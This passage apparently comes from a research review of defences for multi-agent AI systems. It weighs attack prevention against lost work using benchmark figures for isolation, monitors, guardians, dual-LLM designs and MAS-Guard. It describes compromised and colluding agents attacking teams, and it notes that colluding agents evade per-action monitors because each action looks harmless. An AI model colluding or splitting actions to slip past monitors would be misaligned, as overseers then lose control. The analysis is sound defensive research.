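Attacks are probably much rarer in most companies. With one attack per 1,000 tasks, the break-even point rises to about 7,667 tasks. If each completed budget request saves $20 of staff time, immediate isolation pays when an attack costs more than about $770 at the earlier attack rate, or about $153,000 at this lower one. A large company could conceivably lose $153,000 from a leaked list of home addresses, but not from a wrong bonus date.

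The same method gives break-even points for the other two comparisons, again in completed tasks per successful attack:

| Choice | One attack per 5 tasks | One attack per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DynaTrust over no defence | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| Immediate isolation over no defence | 1.0 | 199 |
| Immediate isolation over DynaTrust | 38 | 7,667 |

DynaTrust therefore looks worthwhile even when attacks are rare. But these figures leave out the delay and computing that its jury adds, which Li and colleagues did not measure. If that overhead came to 1 percent of the value of each task, the 5.4 in the table would rise to about 16.

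The calculation also assumes that every task has the same value, that every attack does the same damage, that blocking an attack prevents all of its damage, and that the published rates stay the same when attacks become rarer. The last assumption is doubtful, because part of the loss under immediate isolation may have come from removing real attackers, which also did harmless work between attacks. That part would shrink with fewer attackers. If only the additional false positives reduced completed work, the break-even point at one attack per 1,000 tasks would be nearer 4,700.

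The 2.4-point difference in blocked attacks is a larger source of uncertainty, since it may be partly due to chance. The break-even point would be 18,400 tasks if the true difference were one point, and 3,680 if it were five. At that attack rate, immediate isolation makes sense only where a single attack would do extreme damage.

However, a developer can set different rules for different requests. After a single suspicious message, the payroll agent could refuse all requests for home addresses but keep answering requests for totals. The company would lose very little ordinary work, because few legitimate tasks need the addresses.

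### Task success and security on newer models

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most complete results on newer models. It reports attack success, as well as task completion with and without attacks, on the same tasks for each defence. In the main programming test, several agents running on GPT-5.4 fixed faults in the same software. One agent was compromised in some runs, and agents colluded in others. Each result in the table comes from 50 runs.

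| Defence | Work completed, no attack | Work completed, one compromised agent | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 56.0% | 72% | 30% |
| Safety instructions | 62.5% | 58.5% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 52.0% | 58.0% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 57.5% | 55.5% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-LLM | 46.5% | 48.5% | 48% | 24% |

The monitor is a model that judges each action separately, while the guardian also takes earlier actions into account. In the dual-LLM design, a second model summarises what tools return, so the main agent never reads the original text.

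Only the dual-LLM design clearly reduced completed work, by about nine percentage points. Its summaries leave out information that the agents need, so the loss occurs whether or not anyone attacks. The monitor and the guardian cut the success of a single compromised agent by 60 points without a detectable loss of work. Neither helped against colluding agents, probably because each agent's actions looked harmless when judged separately.

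Safety instructions had no clear effect on anything in this test, though they had reduced cooperation more than any other defence in the simulated laboratory. Newer models may be able to follow a warning without becoming uncooperative, but these results don't establish that, because the two studies measured different things and fixing software rarely requires an agent to follow a strange request from a colleague. Settling the question would require repeating the laboratory test on a newer model.

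The unprotected team completed about as much work with a compromised agent (56.0 percent) as without one (55.5 percent). A developer who looked only at completed work would therefore have missed the attack, which succeeded 72 percent of the time.

Sometimes a limit prevents little because agents rarely do harm without it. In another test, people asked agents to do harmful things in a web browser. Unprotected teams running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 3 and 5 percent of these requests, respectively, and no defence made a clear difference. With Qwen3-235B, the rate was 36 percent, and each of the four defences reduced it to between 7 and 10 percent. For this kind of attack, a developer could get more protection by switching models than by adding a limit.

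Hagag and colleagues used attacks that did not adapt to the defences, which they say probably makes the defences look better than they are. They used a model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, and its judgments matched a human grader's in 91 of 100 sampled runs.

MAS-Guard, a defence built by Kachuee and colleagues, also seems to reduce completed work only slightly. The developer writes a charter for each agent that describes its role and what it may send or receive. Software checks which agents may communicate and in what format, and a separate model judges the content of their messages. The table compares agents with and without MAS-Guard on all six benchmarks.

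| Model | Attack success | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% → 4.8% | 50.0% → 48.4% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% → 8.8% | 59.0% → 58.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% → 4.2% | 50.7% → 50.2% |

On the multi-agent benchmarks alone, attack success for GPT-5.6-Terra fell from about 14 to 5 percent, while task success fell from about 42 to 41 percent. This tradeoff is much better than AgentDoG's on the same tasks.

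In practice, limits on trust may prevent more tasks from being completed than Kachuee and colleagues found. They tested their own system and had an AI model write the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. A company's own charters may fit its work less well and block more of it. The agents also failed many harmless tasks without any defence, which left fewer successes for a limit to prevent. GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, scored only 18.7 percent on one multi-agent benchmark. Kachuee and colleagues measured task success only when there was no attack, and leave measuring it under attack to future studies.

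MAS-Guard's least expensive checks, which software runs without a model, lowered attack success for GPT-5.6-Terra only from 27.1 to 26.4 percent when used alone. Almost all of the protection came from checks by another model, which take time and money even when every message is harmless.

The low score of 18.7 percent came from a benchmark introduced by Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *TAMAS*. The original version has 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks, and combines safety and task success into one Effective Robustness Score. A combined score is convenient for ranking systems, but it relies on an assumption about how much work a prevented attack is worth. The break-even points show that this value depends on the company and on how often anyone attacks it, so a developer still needs separate numbers for safety and task success.

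*WeClawArena* (2026) tests agents that belong to different users and need to cooperate, for example to bargain or arrange travel. It measures task success both without an attacker and under four kinds of attack, the comparison missing from MAS-Guard. After each run, a separate model judges whether the attack caused harm, and its verdict can't change the task score.

### Changing a limit by degrees

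Most of these tests compare having a limit with having none, but a developer choosing a setting needs to know what happens in between. Hagag and colleagues provide some evidence by varying how suspicious an action has to look before the monitor blocks it.

| Blocking threshold | Attack success, one compromised agent | Work completed, no attack | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 55.5% | 0 |
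| 0.9 | 30% | 59.5% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 58.0% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 52.0% | 27 |

At the strictest setting, 0.5, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless runs. The agents usually recovered by trying another approach, and the amount of work they completed was not clearly different from the amount without a monitor. Immediate isolation may have done so much more damage in the tests of DynaTrust because it removed the whole agent instead of blocking single actions.

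If the differences in the table are real, moving from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces completed work by 7.5 percentage points and prevents another 18 percent of attacks. With one attack per 1,000 tasks, the stricter setting would be worthwhile if an attack did more harm than losing about 417 completed tasks (1,000 × 0.075 / 0.18). The loss of work may be partly due to chance, which would make the break-even point lower.

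Delay can matter more than these figures suggest. In a separate test where agents had to divide up software work, Hagag and colleagues left out the monitor's results for the newer models because the monitor was so slow that the agents had completed only about 40 percent of their turns when time ran out. For a company with a deadline, that delay would have meant lost work even if the monitor had never blocked a harmless action.

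The threshold controls how readily a monitor intervenes, not how far one agent trusts another. Neither ORBIT nor MAS-Guard varies trust between peers. Xu and colleagues varied it but didn't measure task success separately, so their results can't show whether a moderate trust level would keep most of the completed work while avoiding most of the exposure.

The best setting may also change during a task. *ATrust* (2026) describes a defence for a single agent that reads outside material. The defence gradually lets in the information the task requires, rather than keeping a fixed boundary between trusted and untrusted information. It kept attack success low and preserved more of the agent's usefulness than fixed boundaries, which often greatly reduced it. A similar rule might let the budgeting agent see averages by role only once the budget needed them, but the tests in *ATrust* did not involve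 requests from peers.
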